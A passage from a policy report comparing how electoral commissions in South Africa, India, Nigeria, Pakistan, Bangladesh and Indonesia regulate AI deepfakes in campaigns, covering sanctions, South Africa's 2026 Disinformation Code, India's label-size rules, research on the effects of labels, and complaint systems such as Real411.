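Under this reading, a cloned-voice recording of a candidate confessing to bribery is a false statement of fact, while a cartoon of the same candidate carrying sacks of cash is probably an opinion. The AI image of President Cyril Ramaphosa throwing money from a car, which Africa Check examined in November 2026, is harder to classify. A court might treat it as a comment on vote-buying or as a forged photograph, depending on how realistic it looked and what the caption claimed.

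The commission cannot impose these penalties itself. Under the Municipal Electoral Act, its chief electoral officer may bring a civil case, and a court may then choose from a long list of sanctions:

- a formal warning, a fine of up to R200,000 or the loss of the election deposit
- a ban on using public media, advertising, holding rallies or receiving state funds
- a reduction in the offender's votes
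- disqualification of a candidate or deregistration of a party.

Under the court rules for the matching list in the 1998 Act, magistrates' courts and the High Court can impose most of these sanctions. Only the Electoral Court can disqualify a candidate or deregister a party. Criminal prosecution is a separate process, and any resulting penalty is added to these sanctions.

If the commission upholds a formal objection to a municipal election before it has determined the result, it can itself reduce the number of votes for a party or candidate, subject to appeal to the Electoral Court. After that, it can amend the result or refer a serious case to the Electoral Court, which can set the election aside. But an election generally cannot be set aside for a breach of the Act unless the breach materially affected the result, which would be very difficult to prove for a single deepfake.

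Another provision, in the Municipal Electoral Act, makes it an offence to impersonate a candidate, a party representative or a member of the commission, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Parliament passed the Act in 2000, presumably with people who pose as officials in mind, but the provision could also cover voice cloning. A court would have to decide whether someone who distributes a synthetic recording of the commission's chair is impersonating the chair. If so, prosecutors would not need to prove an intention to influence the election.

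### The Disinformation Code of September 2026

The Municipal Electoral Act lets the commission issue additional codes to promote free, fair and orderly elections. The commission used this power for the local elections of 4 November 2026. On 30 June it published a draft for comment by 22 July, the Electoral Commission's *Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation in the Local Government Elections* (2026), and it issued the final version on 4 September. Parties and independent candidates pledged to uphold the code at a ceremony on 23 September, reported in SAnews' *Parties and independent candidates pledge to uphold electoral codes* (2026). By then there were 136,790 candidates.

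The final code binds parties, candidates and anyone acting on their instruction, with their authority or for reward, according to the Electoral Commission of South Africa's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026). Among other duties, they must label AI-generated content and publicly correct false or misleading information within 36 hours of becoming aware of it. The draft had given parties 24 hours to correct their own falsehoods and 72 hours to report other people's online, but the final version sets both deadlines at 36 hours.

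The duty to correct may be the code's most useful addition. To convict someone of publishing false election information, a prosecutor has to prove the publisher's intent. Under the code, it should be enough to show that a party knew a video was false and left it uncorrected for more than 36 hours. A dated complaint would be good evidence of when the party found out. The duty applies equally to a party worker who made the fake and one who shared it in good faith.

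The draft also dealt with two problems that labelling does not solve. It barred parties from using audio, images or video to fake another person deceptively, "with or without artificial intelligence". It also forbade them to deflect legitimate criticism or reporting by improperly calling it false. This second rule was meant to deny politicians the "liar's dividend", the advantage they gain by dismissing true material as fake, but the commission would first have to show that the criticism was legitimate.

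The commission says that breaches of the Disinformation Code carry the same consequences as breaches of the main Electoral Code of Conduct. *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, published by allAfrica, reported the same warning from the commission's chair, Mosotho Moepya. The Act largely supports this. It defines "Code" to include any additional code that the commission issues under its powers, forbids those whom the Code binds to break it, and makes a breach an offence with a maximum of ten years in prison.

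The section that automatically binds every party and candidate refers only to the Electoral Code of Conduct in the Act's schedule. An additional code seems to bind them through the undertaking to obey "the Code" that they give when they enter the election. A party that gave its undertaking before 4 September could therefore argue that it had never agreed to these rules. The argument might fail, since the definition of "Code" expressly covers additional codes, but a party facing deregistration would try it. Influencers working for a party for reward give no such undertaking, so the case against them under the code is weaker, although the statutory ban on false information still applies to them.

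The code also applied only to the municipal elections and lapsed when the commission declared the results. It did not cover anonymous accounts with no link to a party. Real411 could take complaints about them, but its operator, Moxii Africa, can only investigate and recommend remedies to the commission and the platforms, according to Polity's *The Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation* (2026).

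The commission said it would also rely on the Cybercrimes Act against deliberate falsehoods by people outside the parties, according to SAnews' *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk*. The Act covers threats and incitement to violence by electronic message, and the sharing of intimate images without consent, including simulated ones, but it has no general offence of lying about an election. A woman candidate shown in a fake nude could use the Act without having to show any effect on the election.

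### One offence in two systems

A South African case about threats of violence has a full set of dates from complaint to penalty, which no deepfake case in the country has. In March 2024 two members of uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), Jacob Zuma's new party, made public statements that the Electoral Court later found to be serious threats intended to intimidate people out of voting (*Electoral Commission v Reddy and Others*, 2024). One of them, Visvin Reddy, was a parliamentary candidate.

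The ANC's provincial branch complained to the commission on 18 March. The commission hired a law firm, which finished investigating on 26 March, but the commission did not go to court until 25 April. It asked the court to disqualify Reddy and to fine each man R200,000. The judges heard the case on 28 May, the day before the election, and ruled on 3 July. They did not disqualify Reddy, but they fined each man R150,000 and suspended the fines for five years on condition that neither offended again.

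Indonesia's 2017 election law makes it an offence to threaten violence in a campaign, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a fine of 24 million rupiah. The law sets a deadline for every stage.

| Stage | South Africa, what happened | Indonesia, the longest the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the complaint | 8 days | 14 working days, by Bawaslu |
| Preparing the case | 30 days | 1 day to pass it to the police, 14 working days for them to investigate, 5 working days for prosecutors to file it |
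| From filing to judgment | 69 days | 7 days |
| Total | 107 days | About 8 weeks |

An appeal in Indonesia adds about two weeks, and prosecutors can send a file back to the police once, which can add a few more days. Even so, a case that started at the beginning of the 75-day campaign in 2023–24 could have ended before polling day. South Africa's Disinformation Code came into force 61 days before the vote. If someone had complained that day and the case had moved at the pace of the Reddy case, the judgment would have come on 20 December, more than six weeks after the election.

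South African courts can move much faster, as they did in the two rulings before the 2014 vote. Much of the delay in the Reddy case came from the commission's month of preparation and from objections by MK and its two members, who disputed the court's jurisdiction, the urgency of the matter and the commission's right to sue.

A deepfake case would probably take even longer than the Reddy case, in which the judges noted that there was no real dispute about the facts. The commission might have to prove that the recording was synthetic, that a particular person had published it and that the person knew it was false. Indonesia's tight deadlines could make this harder, because police may not be able to trace an anonymous account in 14 working days. In either country, the threat of a penalty may influence a party that plans to contest the next election, but a penalty usually comes too late to protect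 voters in the current one.

### Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh

Nigeria's Electoral Act 2022 made it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's withdrawal, or one about a candidate's character that could damage their chances. The offence carried up to six months in prison. The Act did not mention AI, but the offence covered forged recordings as well as printed rumours. Nigeria replaced the Act in February 2026 with a new Electoral Act, which governs the elections of January and February 2027.

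INEC's own lawyers prosecute electoral offences in Nigeria, but INEC depends on the police for arrests and most of the evidence. Its former chair Mahmood Yakubu repeatedly supported a separate body for electoral offences because INEC could not run elections and pursue thousands of suspects at the same time. The constitution lets INEC deregister a party for reasons such as winning too few votes or seats, but not for lying. In practice, INEC influences a party that spreads a deepfake mainly through publicity and the threat of a slow prosecution.

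Pakistan's commission has far more direct power. The Elections Act, 2017 makes publishing a false statement a corrupt practice, punishable by up to three years in prison. The commission writes a code of conduct in consultation with the parties. Its monitoring officers can fine candidates up to 50,000 rupees for breaking the code, and the commission can disqualify repeat offenders. It also has the same power as a High Court to punish contempt. In January 2024, five weeks before the general election, it indicted the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan for contempt over remarks about the commission and its chief. Khan's supporters saw this as silencing a critic, while the commission said it was defending its authority. South Africa's commission must ask a court to impose a penalty, which avoids this difficulty.

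In November 2025, ahead of the February 2026 election, Bangladesh's commission issued a code of conduct that barred parties and candidates from using AI to mislead voters or defame rivals. Violators faced up to six months in prison or a fine of up to 150,000 taka, and the commission can cancel a candidacy for a serious breach of electoral law without going to court first. On paper, this power makes its approach the most direct in the region. But the code applied only to parties and candidates, and many of the AI items that researchers counted came from pages that merely favoured a party. Unless investigators could link such a page to a campaign, the commission would have to rely on criminal law to act against it.

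### False-news laws and their critics

African governments had been writing such criminal laws for years before voice cloning became cheap. Africa Check found that the number of laws and regulations on misinformation in 11 countries rose from about 17 in 2016 to 31 in 2021, according to International IDEA. International IDEA's policy paper recommends that West African commissions work with legislators on laws that criminalise coordinated election disinformation while protecting freedom of speech.

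Critics of these laws object that governments use them mainly against journalists and opponents, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. In Bangladesh, the law minister told parliament in 2023 that there had been more than 7,000 cases under the 2018 Digital Security Act, whose targets included many journalists and government critics. In Nigeria, the security service charged the activist and former presidential candidate Omoyele Sowore under the Cybercrimes Act in September 2025 for calling President Bola Tinubu a criminal on social media. In January 2025, Pakistan made spreading false information online an offence punishable by up to three years in prison, and journalists protested across the country. None of these examples involved a deepfake, but they show how police and governments use wide discretion over speech, and a broad deepfake offence would give them more of it.

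Courts have accepted much of the free-speech objection to laws against false information. The regional court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled in 2020 that a section of Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act on offensive and false messages violated freedom of expression, and told Nigeria to change it. Parliament narrowed the section in 2024, but prosecutors used the amended Act against Sowore in 2025. In March 2024 Indonesia's Constitutional Court struck down false-news offences dating from 1946, after a challenge by two activists charged under them. South Africa's Constitutional Court left the ban on false election information in place in 2015 but limited it to statements of fact.

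South Africa's commission tried to answer the objection in the text of its code. The commission says the final version permits lawful criticism, opinion, fair reporting, satire and parody. The draft had protected only criticism, opinion, commentary and fair reporting about the commission itself. The wider wording was an improvement because the draft also told parties not to support "any views that improperly undermine" trust in the commission, including by inaction. That clause could have worried a party that honestly believed the commission had miscounted votes. The code applies only to people who chose to take part in the election or to work for those who did, and a court decides on any penalty.

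These protections are strong for a law on political speech, and they limit what the code can do. The code does not cover an anonymous page that posts a fake confession two days before the vote, so the authorities can pursue its owner only under laws that apply to everybody. The police and prosecutors decide which of these cases to bring. A commission can refer a case to them, but it cannot ensure that they treat a fake that hurts the opposition as seriously as one that hurts the government.

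## Rules that make parties label AI-generated campaign material

Labelling rules let parties use AI in campaign material if they label it. Court cases over fakes are slow, and these rules are simpler for a commission to check, because an official who finds an unlabelled AI video on a party's page does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. India's election commission developed its rule through three advisories, the last of which specifies how big the label must be.

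### India's three advisories

The Election Commission of India's advisory of 6 May 2024, issued during the general election, did not require parties to label AI-generated material. It told them not to publish or circulate deepfake audio or video. If they did, they had to remove it within three hours of learning about it and warn the person responsible in the party (Election Commission of India, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). The commission presented these instructions as reminders of existing law and added others unrelated to AI, such as keeping children out of campaigns. It did not specify who could notify a party or how, so a party could dispute when the three hours had begun.

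The 2024 advisory applied only to deceptive material. According to *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), by the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, parties were not to spread synthetic information that reasonably appears authentic but dishonestly or fraudulently deceives the recipient. A cloned voice with a clear disclaimer would probably have been allowed, but the commission did not yet ask for disclaimers.

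The Election Commission of India issued an advisory on 16 January 2025, before Delhi's state election. Parties had to label any images, video, audio or other material that AI had generated or "significantly altered" with a notation such as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content", and to put disclaimers on campaign advertisements that used it. National Herald's *Transparency on AI use in poll campaigns* included a video from the Aam Aadmi Party in which B. R. Ambedkar, the chief drafter of India's constitution, who died in 1956, blesses the party's leader. The advisory allowed a party to post such a video if it labelled it. The commission wanted the labels to be prominent but did not define "prominent", so small grey text in a corner might have been enough.

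On 9 October 2025, with the Bihar campaign under way, the commission repeated the labelling duty and promised a "strict watch" on social media, in the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025). Fifteen days later it issued a third advisory, which was much more detailed. Deccan Herald's *Contaminating level playing field* and Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI generated content in political campaigns* (2025) set out the new duties:

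- A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, at the top of the screen for video, or the first 10% of an audio clip's running time.
- Parties must name whoever was responsible for generating the material, either in the caption or in the metadata (the information stored inside the file).
- Parties must not publish unlawful material that misrepresents a person's identity, voice or appearance without consent and is likely to mislead voters.
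- Parties must remove misleading AI material from their official accounts within three hours of notice.
- Parties must keep records of their AI campaign material, which the commission can ask to see.

The records must include the creator's details and timestamps, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025). These records could be more useful to an investigator than the label, because the commission can ask a party who made a video and when. A party that cannot answer has broken the rule even if the video was not deceptive. The advisory applies to every later general election and by-election until the commission withdraws or replaces it.

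### What 10% looks like

The size rule works out as follows for some common formats.

| Material | Size or length | Smallest label |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical phone video | 1080 × 1920 pixels | Full-width band 192 pixels high |
| Landscape video | 1920 × 1080 pixels | Full-width band 108 pixels high |
| Square image | 1080 × 1080 pixels | Full-width band 108 pixels high |
| Audio clip | 60 seconds | First 6 seconds |
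| Short voice message | 8 seconds | First 0.8 seconds |

On an upright phone with a 1080 by 1920 screen, a band 192 pixels high covers 10% of the screen and is hard to miss. A landscape video on the same phone is only about 608 pixels high, so a band covering 10% of the video is about 61 pixels high and covers only about 3% of the screen. The wording "visible display area" could mean either the video or the screen.

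The audio rule is less practical. It is unclear whether the notice must fill the first 10% of a clip or only occur within it. If it must fill that portion, a 30-minute speech in a cloned voice would open with three minutes of disclaimer. An eight-second message leaves only 0.8 seconds, barely enough time to say "AI-generated". Cutting the first six seconds of a 60-second clip also removes the whole notice, which matters in a country where so much political audio travels by WhatsApp. A band across the top of a video remains after trimming, though it can be cropped out.

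India's information technology ministry proposed the same 10% standard for platforms in October 2025 but dropped the figure from its final rules in February 2026. The 10% standard therefore binds parties only through an advisory, which has less legal force than the ministry's rules.

### South Africa's code and the voluntary guidelines

South Africa's Disinformation Code of September 2026 requires parties and candidates to label AI-generated content clearly before they distribute it, but sets no minimum label size. The Electoral Commission's draft told them to consider the nature, purpose and likely consequence of the content, how much of it was synthetic, and the importance of avoiding confusion about whether it was authentic. Under the draft's approach, an AI-drawn sunset behind a genuine photograph of a candidate needs a much less conspicuous label than a cloned voice. This is more sensible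 than requiring the same label for both, but harder to enforce than a minimum size, because whether a label is appropriate is open to argument.

India requires parties to remove a falsehood within three hours, while the South African code gives a party 36 hours from when it learns of false information to retract and correct it in public. Under the code, the party must also censure those responsible where appropriate. Removal stops new viewers from finding a fake on the party's page but doesn't correct it for people who have already seen it. A public correction can reach some of them, but at the end of a campaign the 36 hours can run past the start of voting. A party that learned at 8 p.m. on Monday 2 November 2026 that it had posted a false video would have had until 8 a.m. on Wednesday, an hour after the polls opened.

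The draft was inconsistent about timing, calling for "immediate steps" to correct disinformation in one clause and allowing 24 hours in another. ActionSA, an opposition party, asked for clear deadlines and explicit protection of satire and parody, according to Polity's *ActionSA calls for stronger safeguards against election disinformation* (2026). The final code met both requests, though other commenters may have asked for the same changes.

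Before the code, South African parties had only voluntary guidance. Media Monitoring Africa, a non-profit now called Moxii Africa, wrote *Guidelines for Using Generative AI* (2023) with the consultancy Alt Advisory, drawing on the AI policies of news organisations such as the BBC and the Associated Press. The guidelines recommended that each party write and publish its own policy, name the people who would oversee its AI systems, and commit to not making deepfakes. They favoured disclosure on each item over a single statement that the party uses AI. They also recommended that parties be open about using AI in internal decisions such as choosing candidates, a use of AI that neither the Indian advisories nor the South African code's labelling duty covers.

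The guidelines' main weakness was that they let each party decide what would happen if it broke its own policy. Media Monitoring Africa warned parties against endorsing the guidelines without following them. When the organisation presented them in Daily Maverick (2024), weeks before the national election, it used Google's Gemini to write the summary and told readers so, which is the kind of disclosure it wanted from parties.

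### What a labelling rule covers

Commissions that require labels must decide how much alteration triggers the requirement. India's January 2025 advisory applied to material that AI had "significantly altered". The October version dropped "significantly" and covers any "AI-altered" image, audio or video. Read literally, this includes a recording of a genuine speech from which a phone's AI has removed background noise. Parties would then have to put the same label on that speech as on an invented one, and voters would learn little from it. If parties don't label trivial edits, each must guess which edits the commission will excuse.

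The October size rule covers only images, audio and video, while the January advisory also mentioned "other materials", which could include text. AI-written posts like those the Rwandan network sent in 2024 therefore need no label under the October rule. Neither do clips edited without AI, such as the cropped one of Uddhav Thackeray. Most of the election falsehoods that BOOM checked in 2024 involved no AI, so even full compliance with a labelling rule would have affected only a small part of them. ActionSA wanted South Africa's labels to cover "digitally altered" content as well, which would mean labelling the Thackeray clip if the party that posted it admitted to the edit.

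An obvious joke did not break the 2024 advisory, because it fooled nobody. Since 2025, whether material needs a label has depended on how the party made it. The monkey character that the Congress party used for satire in Bihar, described in BOOM's *Loudspeakers to language models*, therefore needs a label if AI drew it. Under this rule, officials do not have to decide what is funny or who might be fooled. The label takes up a tenth of the screen, which is a small burden on satirists compared with a ban. South Africa's code permits satire and parody but does not clearly exempt a party's AI-generated jokes from labelling.

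India's consent rule also concerns deception. It would allow Imran Khan's authorised voice clone if the clone were labelled. Dead people cannot consent, but parties in Tamil Nadu often recreate them with AI. In the 2026 campaign, an AI video showed C. N. Annadurai, a former chief minister who died in 1969, seeking support for a party founded in 2024. The advisory does not make clear whether a family could consent on his behalf, or whether a labelled video of a man everyone knows to be dead misleads anyone. Brazil's electoral court set a stricter rule in 2024, banning synthetic images and voices that help or harm a candidate even if the person depicted has agreed.

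The hardest choice is how far a party should answer for its supporters. India's duties fall on parties, candidates and their campaign representatives, and the three-hour removal rule applies to official accounts. In October 2025 the commission also told candidates to inform it of their authentic social media accounts (Election Commission of India, *Political Parties to get advertisements pre-certified by MCMC*, 2025). The list makes it easy to tell whether an account is official, but a party that wants to post something unlabelled would also know to use an account that isn't on it.

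South Africa's draft had conflicting provisions on which platforms a party had to monitor. It limited a party's oversight to platforms under its "direct control", yet told it to take reasonable steps to monitor its own "or associated" platforms, including posts by third parties. This duty would clearly cover a fake that a stranger posted in the comments on a party's Facebook page. It might also cover the same fake on a fan page, depending on what "associated" means.

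If a commission went further and held parties responsible for anything posted in their favour, a rival could open a fake fan page, post an unlabelled deepfake and report it. The narrower rule is fairer, although it leaves out many of the accounts that matter most.

### Whether parties complied

In September 2025, election officers in all 243 Bihar constituencies had orders to watch for unlabelled AI material and treat it as a violation of the Model Code, according to Patna Press (2025). A member of the social media team of the Rashtriya Janata Dal, a major party in the state, told BOOM that the party built reels by joining AI clips of seven or eight seconds. The commission published no count of labelled and unlabelled posts, so the compliance rate in Bihar is unknown. When it issued its October advisory, nine months after labels became compulsory, it complained that hyper-realistic fakes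 were "contaminating" fair competition, according to LatestLY's *ECI issues advisory to control misuse of AI generated content*. This suggests that the January rule had achieved little, though the commission did not say whether the fakes came from parties or from anonymous accounts.

Further evidence from the state elections of spring 2026 is mostly discouraging. The Indian news site The Quint found at least 19 AI-generated election videos that circulated in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu between January and April. None had a label from the account or the platform, and official accounts of major parties had shared several of them. Those accounts broke the rule or at least ignored its purpose. The rate of compliance can't be estimated from these videos, because a fact-checker has little reason to collect properly labelled ones.

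A larger study, by the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a Netherlands-based advocacy group, covered Assam. It analysed more than 2,400 posts from November 2025 to early April 2026 and classed at least 432 as probably AI-generated. *The Reel Election* (Rizwan, 2026) reported that these had over 45 million views and that most carried no disclosure. But the article's only figures for unlabelled posts are 64 on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, a total of 172, or 40% of the 432. Those figures appear in a passage about the platforms' failure to act, so they may count something narrower than missing labels.

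Many of the 432 posts may not have broken the commission's rule. The advisory binds only parties, candidates and their representatives, and many accounts in the study disclosed no owner or affiliation. One Instagram account, Politooons, received 40.2 million of the views with 102 posts. DAHRD considers it a coordinated operation that pushed themes favourable to the governing BJP. The study also covers more than four months before the commission announced the elections on 15 March 2026. The commission's campaign rules apply from the announcement, so a party could publish unlabelled AI videos before then without breaking them.

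DAHRD's stronger evidence concerns accounts with an official connection. It counted 119 violations of the election rules, 15 of them linked to the personal account of Assam's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, and found no public takedown, warning or penalty for any of the 119. The count relies on the advocacy group's own judgment of what is a violation, and not all of the violations concerned labels.

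The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) reports that the commission acted on more than 11,000 posts and links between 15 March and 19 April, with measures such as removal, police cases and rebuttals. The total includes posts that threatened public order and false claims about polling, and the commission gave no separate number for AI-generated content or missing labels. It could measure compliance with the labelling rules fairly cheaply by drawing a random sample of posts from the accounts that candidates declare and checking how many of the AI-generated ones have a label.

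South Africa's vote of November 2026 provides even less evidence of whether parties obeyed the code, because the published complaint totals do not show how many unlabelled items came from parties. AI-generated fakes circulated, but those with no known author are not evidence either way.

### What labels do to belief

Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several kinds of label in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, published in 2025. Every label reduced participants' belief in the claims they saw, but labels that said only that AI had generated the content had little effect on whether people expected to engage with the post. Such a label may therefore protect the person who reads it without doing much to slow the post's spread.

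The wording of the label also matters. Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,000 people in five countries, including India, which terms fitted different kinds of content. The terms people most consistently applied to content made with AI were those that mentioned AI, such as "AI generated". India's commission accepts "Digitally Enhanced" as an alternative, which a voter could easily take to mean that the picture had been sharpened.

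A label about how something was made does not tell people whether it is true. In a study published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A party that uses AI to translate an honest speech would therefore lose credibility by obeying the rule. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that AI disclaimers on political advertisements hurt the candidate who had made the advertisement, even when the use of AI was not deceptive. Disclaimers on attack advertisements did not help the candidate being attacked.

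This gives parties a reason to leave labels off, especially when nobody seems to get punished. It also means that parties with harmless material are likely to comply more than those with something to hide.

A fake can still have some influence on people who know it is fake. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, participants who watched a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing still relied on it when judging that person, despite a specific warning that the video was fake. Labels seem to have even less effect on arguments. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy, and telling them that AI wrote the messages did not make the messages less persuasive. That is reasonable, since an argument's merit does not depend on who wrote it, but it means that labels offer little protection against large amounts of automated persuasion.

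Labelling rules may also make unlabelled deepfakes more believable. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when they put warnings on some false headlines, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them. If AI labels work the same way, voters used to seeing labels on AI videos would be more likely to trust an anonymous deepfake without one, and this danger would grow as more parties complied. But those experiments used fact-checkers' warnings, and labels that parties apply to their own videos may not lead voters to assume that unlabelled videos have been checked.

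Genuine recordings can lose credibility too. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found in 2022 that general warnings about deepfakes did not help people identify manipulated political videos and made them more likely to disbelieve real ones. Those warnings were closer to a public awareness campaign than to a label on one video. Doubt about real videos would add to the liar's dividend, and a politician caught on a genuine recording could argue that its lack of a label proves nothing. Most of these experiments were surveys conducted in the United States, and their results may not apply to a voice message from a relative in Bihar.

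## Receiving complaints and watching social media

A commission can enforce a labelling rule or a ban on fakes only against material it knows about. It can rely on people to report suspect posts, or its staff can search for them. South Africa has relied mainly on reports since 2019, when its commission and Media Monitoring Africa, now Moxii Africa, launched Real411. India uses both methods, while in Nigeria and Ghana independent fact-checkers have done much of this work.

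### How Real411 handles a complaint

Anyone can use Real411 free of charge, and the Electoral Commission of South Africa made it the reporting channel for the 2026 Disinformation Code. Five days before that year's municipal vote, SAnews set out the procedure:

1. The complainant submits the post through the Real411 website with supporting evidence.
2. The Digital Complaints Committee checks whether the complaint falls within scope.
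3. A sub-committee decides what to do, which may mean referring the case to the commission, the police, the Human Rights Commission, the Press Ombud or the Electoral Court.
4. The complainant learns the outcome and how to appeal.
5. A complainant who disagrees can write to the secretariat with the complaint number and reasons, and the case goes to the Appeals Committee.

Media Monitoring Africa's *Tracking Trends from Real411* (2024), a report to the commission on that year's national election, describes in more detail how reviewers decided. A complaint was in scope if the content was online, concerned the election and could reasonably amount to one of four harms: misinformation or disinformation, hate speech, incitement, or harassment of journalists. Reviewers adapted the definitions from existing law, so they judged a false post against the Electoral Act's ban on false information. Three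 reviewers, with media, technical and legal expertise, each gave an opinion with reasons, and a senior member of the secretariat made the final decision. They could also decide that the public interest favoured leaving a post up even though it met a definition. The secretariat published each outcome with its reasons, and Zak Yacoob, a retired Constitutional Court judge, chaired appeals.

These decisions are only recommendations, and the commission cannot make them binding. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Appeal held that the commission may not rule on an alleged breach of the Electoral Code. It can only try to settle the matter between the parties or take it to court. Partly for this reason, Media Monitoring Africa's reviewers decided the 2024 complaints, and commission staff viewed them mainly to stay informed.

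Using outside reviewers also avoids a conflict of interest. Many of the 2024 complaints were about claims that the commission was rigging the vote, or about attacks on its deputy chair, Janet Love. Voters who believed those claims would have been unlikely to trust the commission if it ruled them false.

A complaint can lead to a legal investigation by the Electoral Commission's Directorate for Electoral Offences. When it launched Real411, the commission explained that the directorate uses independent lawyers to investigate breaches between the proclamation of an election and the results. TechCentral reported in December 2023 that the directorate received all of Real411's election complaints.

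The four harms do not cover every breach of the labelling rules. A party that posts a harmless AI-generated video without a label breaks the Disinformation Code, but the video is not disinformation, hate speech, incitement or harassment. Reviewers who kept to the 2024 criteria would have to reject a complaint about it.

### What the complaint figures measure

The totals in news reports cover very different periods.

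| Election | Period | Complaints | What else is known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First month of the pilot | More than 70 | Reviewers had decided 34 and found no deliberate disinformation | SAnews |
| 2019 | Election period | 99 | | Media Monitoring Africa |
| 2021 | Election period | 50 | | Media Monitoring Africa |
| 2024 | Up to 31 May, two days after the vote | About 200 | | Media Monitoring Africa |
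| 2024 | Whole election period | 289 | Reviewers upheld 53% of the misinformation and disinformation complaints they decided | Media Monitoring Africa |
| 2026 | 31 July to 31 August | 184 | 60% related to elections | Moxii Africa |
| 2026 | Up to 20 October, start not given | More than 700 | Many involved misused photographs or AI-generated content | Patel |
| 2026 | Voting week, exact dates not given | 34 | 20 concerned X | ITWeb |

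The totals of 700 and 34 can both be right if the 34 covers only the days of voting, as it probably does. It cannot cover the whole campaign, because August alone brought about 110 election complaints. If the 700 is a running total from 31 July, about 516 complaints arrived between 1 September and 20 October, or 72 a week. ITWeb published the figure of 34 on the Thursday morning after the vote, three days after special voting began on Monday. Thirty-four complaints in three days is equivalent to 79 a week, almost the same rate. On this reading, complaints did not surge in voting week, when a peak would be expected.

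Comparing 2026 with 2024 is harder. All 289 complaints in 2024 related to the election, but if August's 60% share applied to all 700 complaints in 2026, only about 420 of them did. That would be an increase of about 45%, whereas the raw totals more than doubled. Even the direction of change is uncertain. Globe Post's *Media Monitoring Africa (MMA) flags over 300 cases of mis/disinformation* (2024) quotes Thandi Smith, MMA's head of programmes, as saying that Real411 had received over 1,000 complaints. If that figure counted every submission, the equivalent total may have fallen in 2026.

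The 53% is a share of the decided complaints about misinformation and disinformation, and Media Monitoring Africa did not say how many there were. A dismissal does not mean that a post was true, since reviewers also asked whether it could harm the election. The published figures for 2024 and 2026 do not show what share of complaints involved AI or how long decisions took. The closest measure of speed is from the 2019 pilot, when the committee decided fewer than half of the complaints within a month.

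How quickly complaints are reviewed probably depends on the number of reviewers. Each complaint that passes the scope check needs three first-round opinions, so 289 complaints require up to 867 opinions and 700 require up to 2,100. Media Monitoring Africa relied largely on volunteers who fitted the reviews around their jobs, and it had to raise its own money to run Real411.

Two other South African totals from November 2026 are separate from the Real411 count. Asked about irregularities the day after the vote, the commission's deputy chief electoral officer, Masego Sheburi, cited just over 800 complaints, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). eNCA's *IEC receives over 1,700 objections to 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026) reports that the commission also received 1,708 formal objections to the elections. Adding either figure to the Real411 total would greatly exaggerate how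 much disinformation was reported.

### Apps, monitoring rooms and fact-checkers

India's cVIGIL app, which the election commission introduced in 2018, works best for offences that happen in a particular place. A user takes a photograph or a short video, and the app attaches the location. The district control room is supposed to assign a field team within five minutes, and the team then has 15 minutes to reach the spot and 30 to investigate. The returning officer, who runs the election in that constituency, has another 50 minutes to decide, so the whole process should take at most 100 minutes. In the first two weeks of the 2024 general election campaign, the commission received more than 79,000 complaints through the app and said it had resolved 89% of them within that time. About 58,500 of the complaints concerned illegal hoardings and banners.

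The app does not accept files from the phone's gallery, which stops people from submitting old or doctored pictures but also stops a voter from submitting a deepfake received on WhatsApp. The voter could film the screen of another phone, but the app would record the voter's location, not where the file came from. A field team can take down a banner in 100 minutes, but it has no physical location to visit when the complaint is about an anonymous account.

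For broadcasting and social media, the commission relies on Media Certification and Monitoring Committees in each district and state. They approve political advertisements before parties run them on television or online, and they look for "paid news", meaning favourable coverage that a candidate has secretly bought. They can find material that nobody has reported. But advance approval covers only what a party submits as advertising, so it misses a fake that supporters spread without paying a platform.

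In Nigeria, INEC's Election Monitoring and Support Centre mostly tracks practical matters such as the delivery of materials. A coalition of fact-checking groups watched for false claims during the 2023 election, and Ghanaian fact-checkers formed a similar coalition in 2024. These coalitions can publish under their own names without waiting for officials, which may help with voters who distrust the commission, but they cannot order a party to do anything. In May 2025 INEC announced an AI division within its technology department, whose concerns include disinformation. The January 2027 election will be the division's first national election.

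The United Nations Development Programme's iVerify is a software package for local fact-checking teams. It was first used in Zambia's 2021 election, and later in Kenya, Sierra Leone and Liberia. Members of the public send in claims, and the local team researches them and publishes its findings. An iVerify team decides whether a claim is true, while Real411's reviewers decide whether a post meets a legal definition. For example, a rumour circulated in South Africa in 2024 that people with false nails could not vote. A fact-checker can call this false, but a Real411 reviewer also has to consider whether it could harm the election.

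South Africa's electoral commission has added more active monitoring. It advertised several social media jobs after the 2024 election, according to Daily Maverick. In 2026 it invited the public to become "Rover Spotters", volunteers who look for suspect posts and help check them.

### What these channels miss

Private messages are the largest gap in complaints and monitoring. WhatsApp is far more widely used in South Africa than X, yet in 2024 X accounted for 63% of Real411 complaints and WhatsApp for 10%. Outsiders cannot see what a WhatsApp group shares, so a complaint depends on a member doubting the message and reporting it. In December 2023, for example, a fabricated recording made a Democratic Alliance MP appear to say that the party's leader had pledged the Western Cape as collateral for a loan. TikTok removed the video, but TechCentral reported that it had spread widely on WhatsApp,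 where people monitoring only TikTok would not have seen it.

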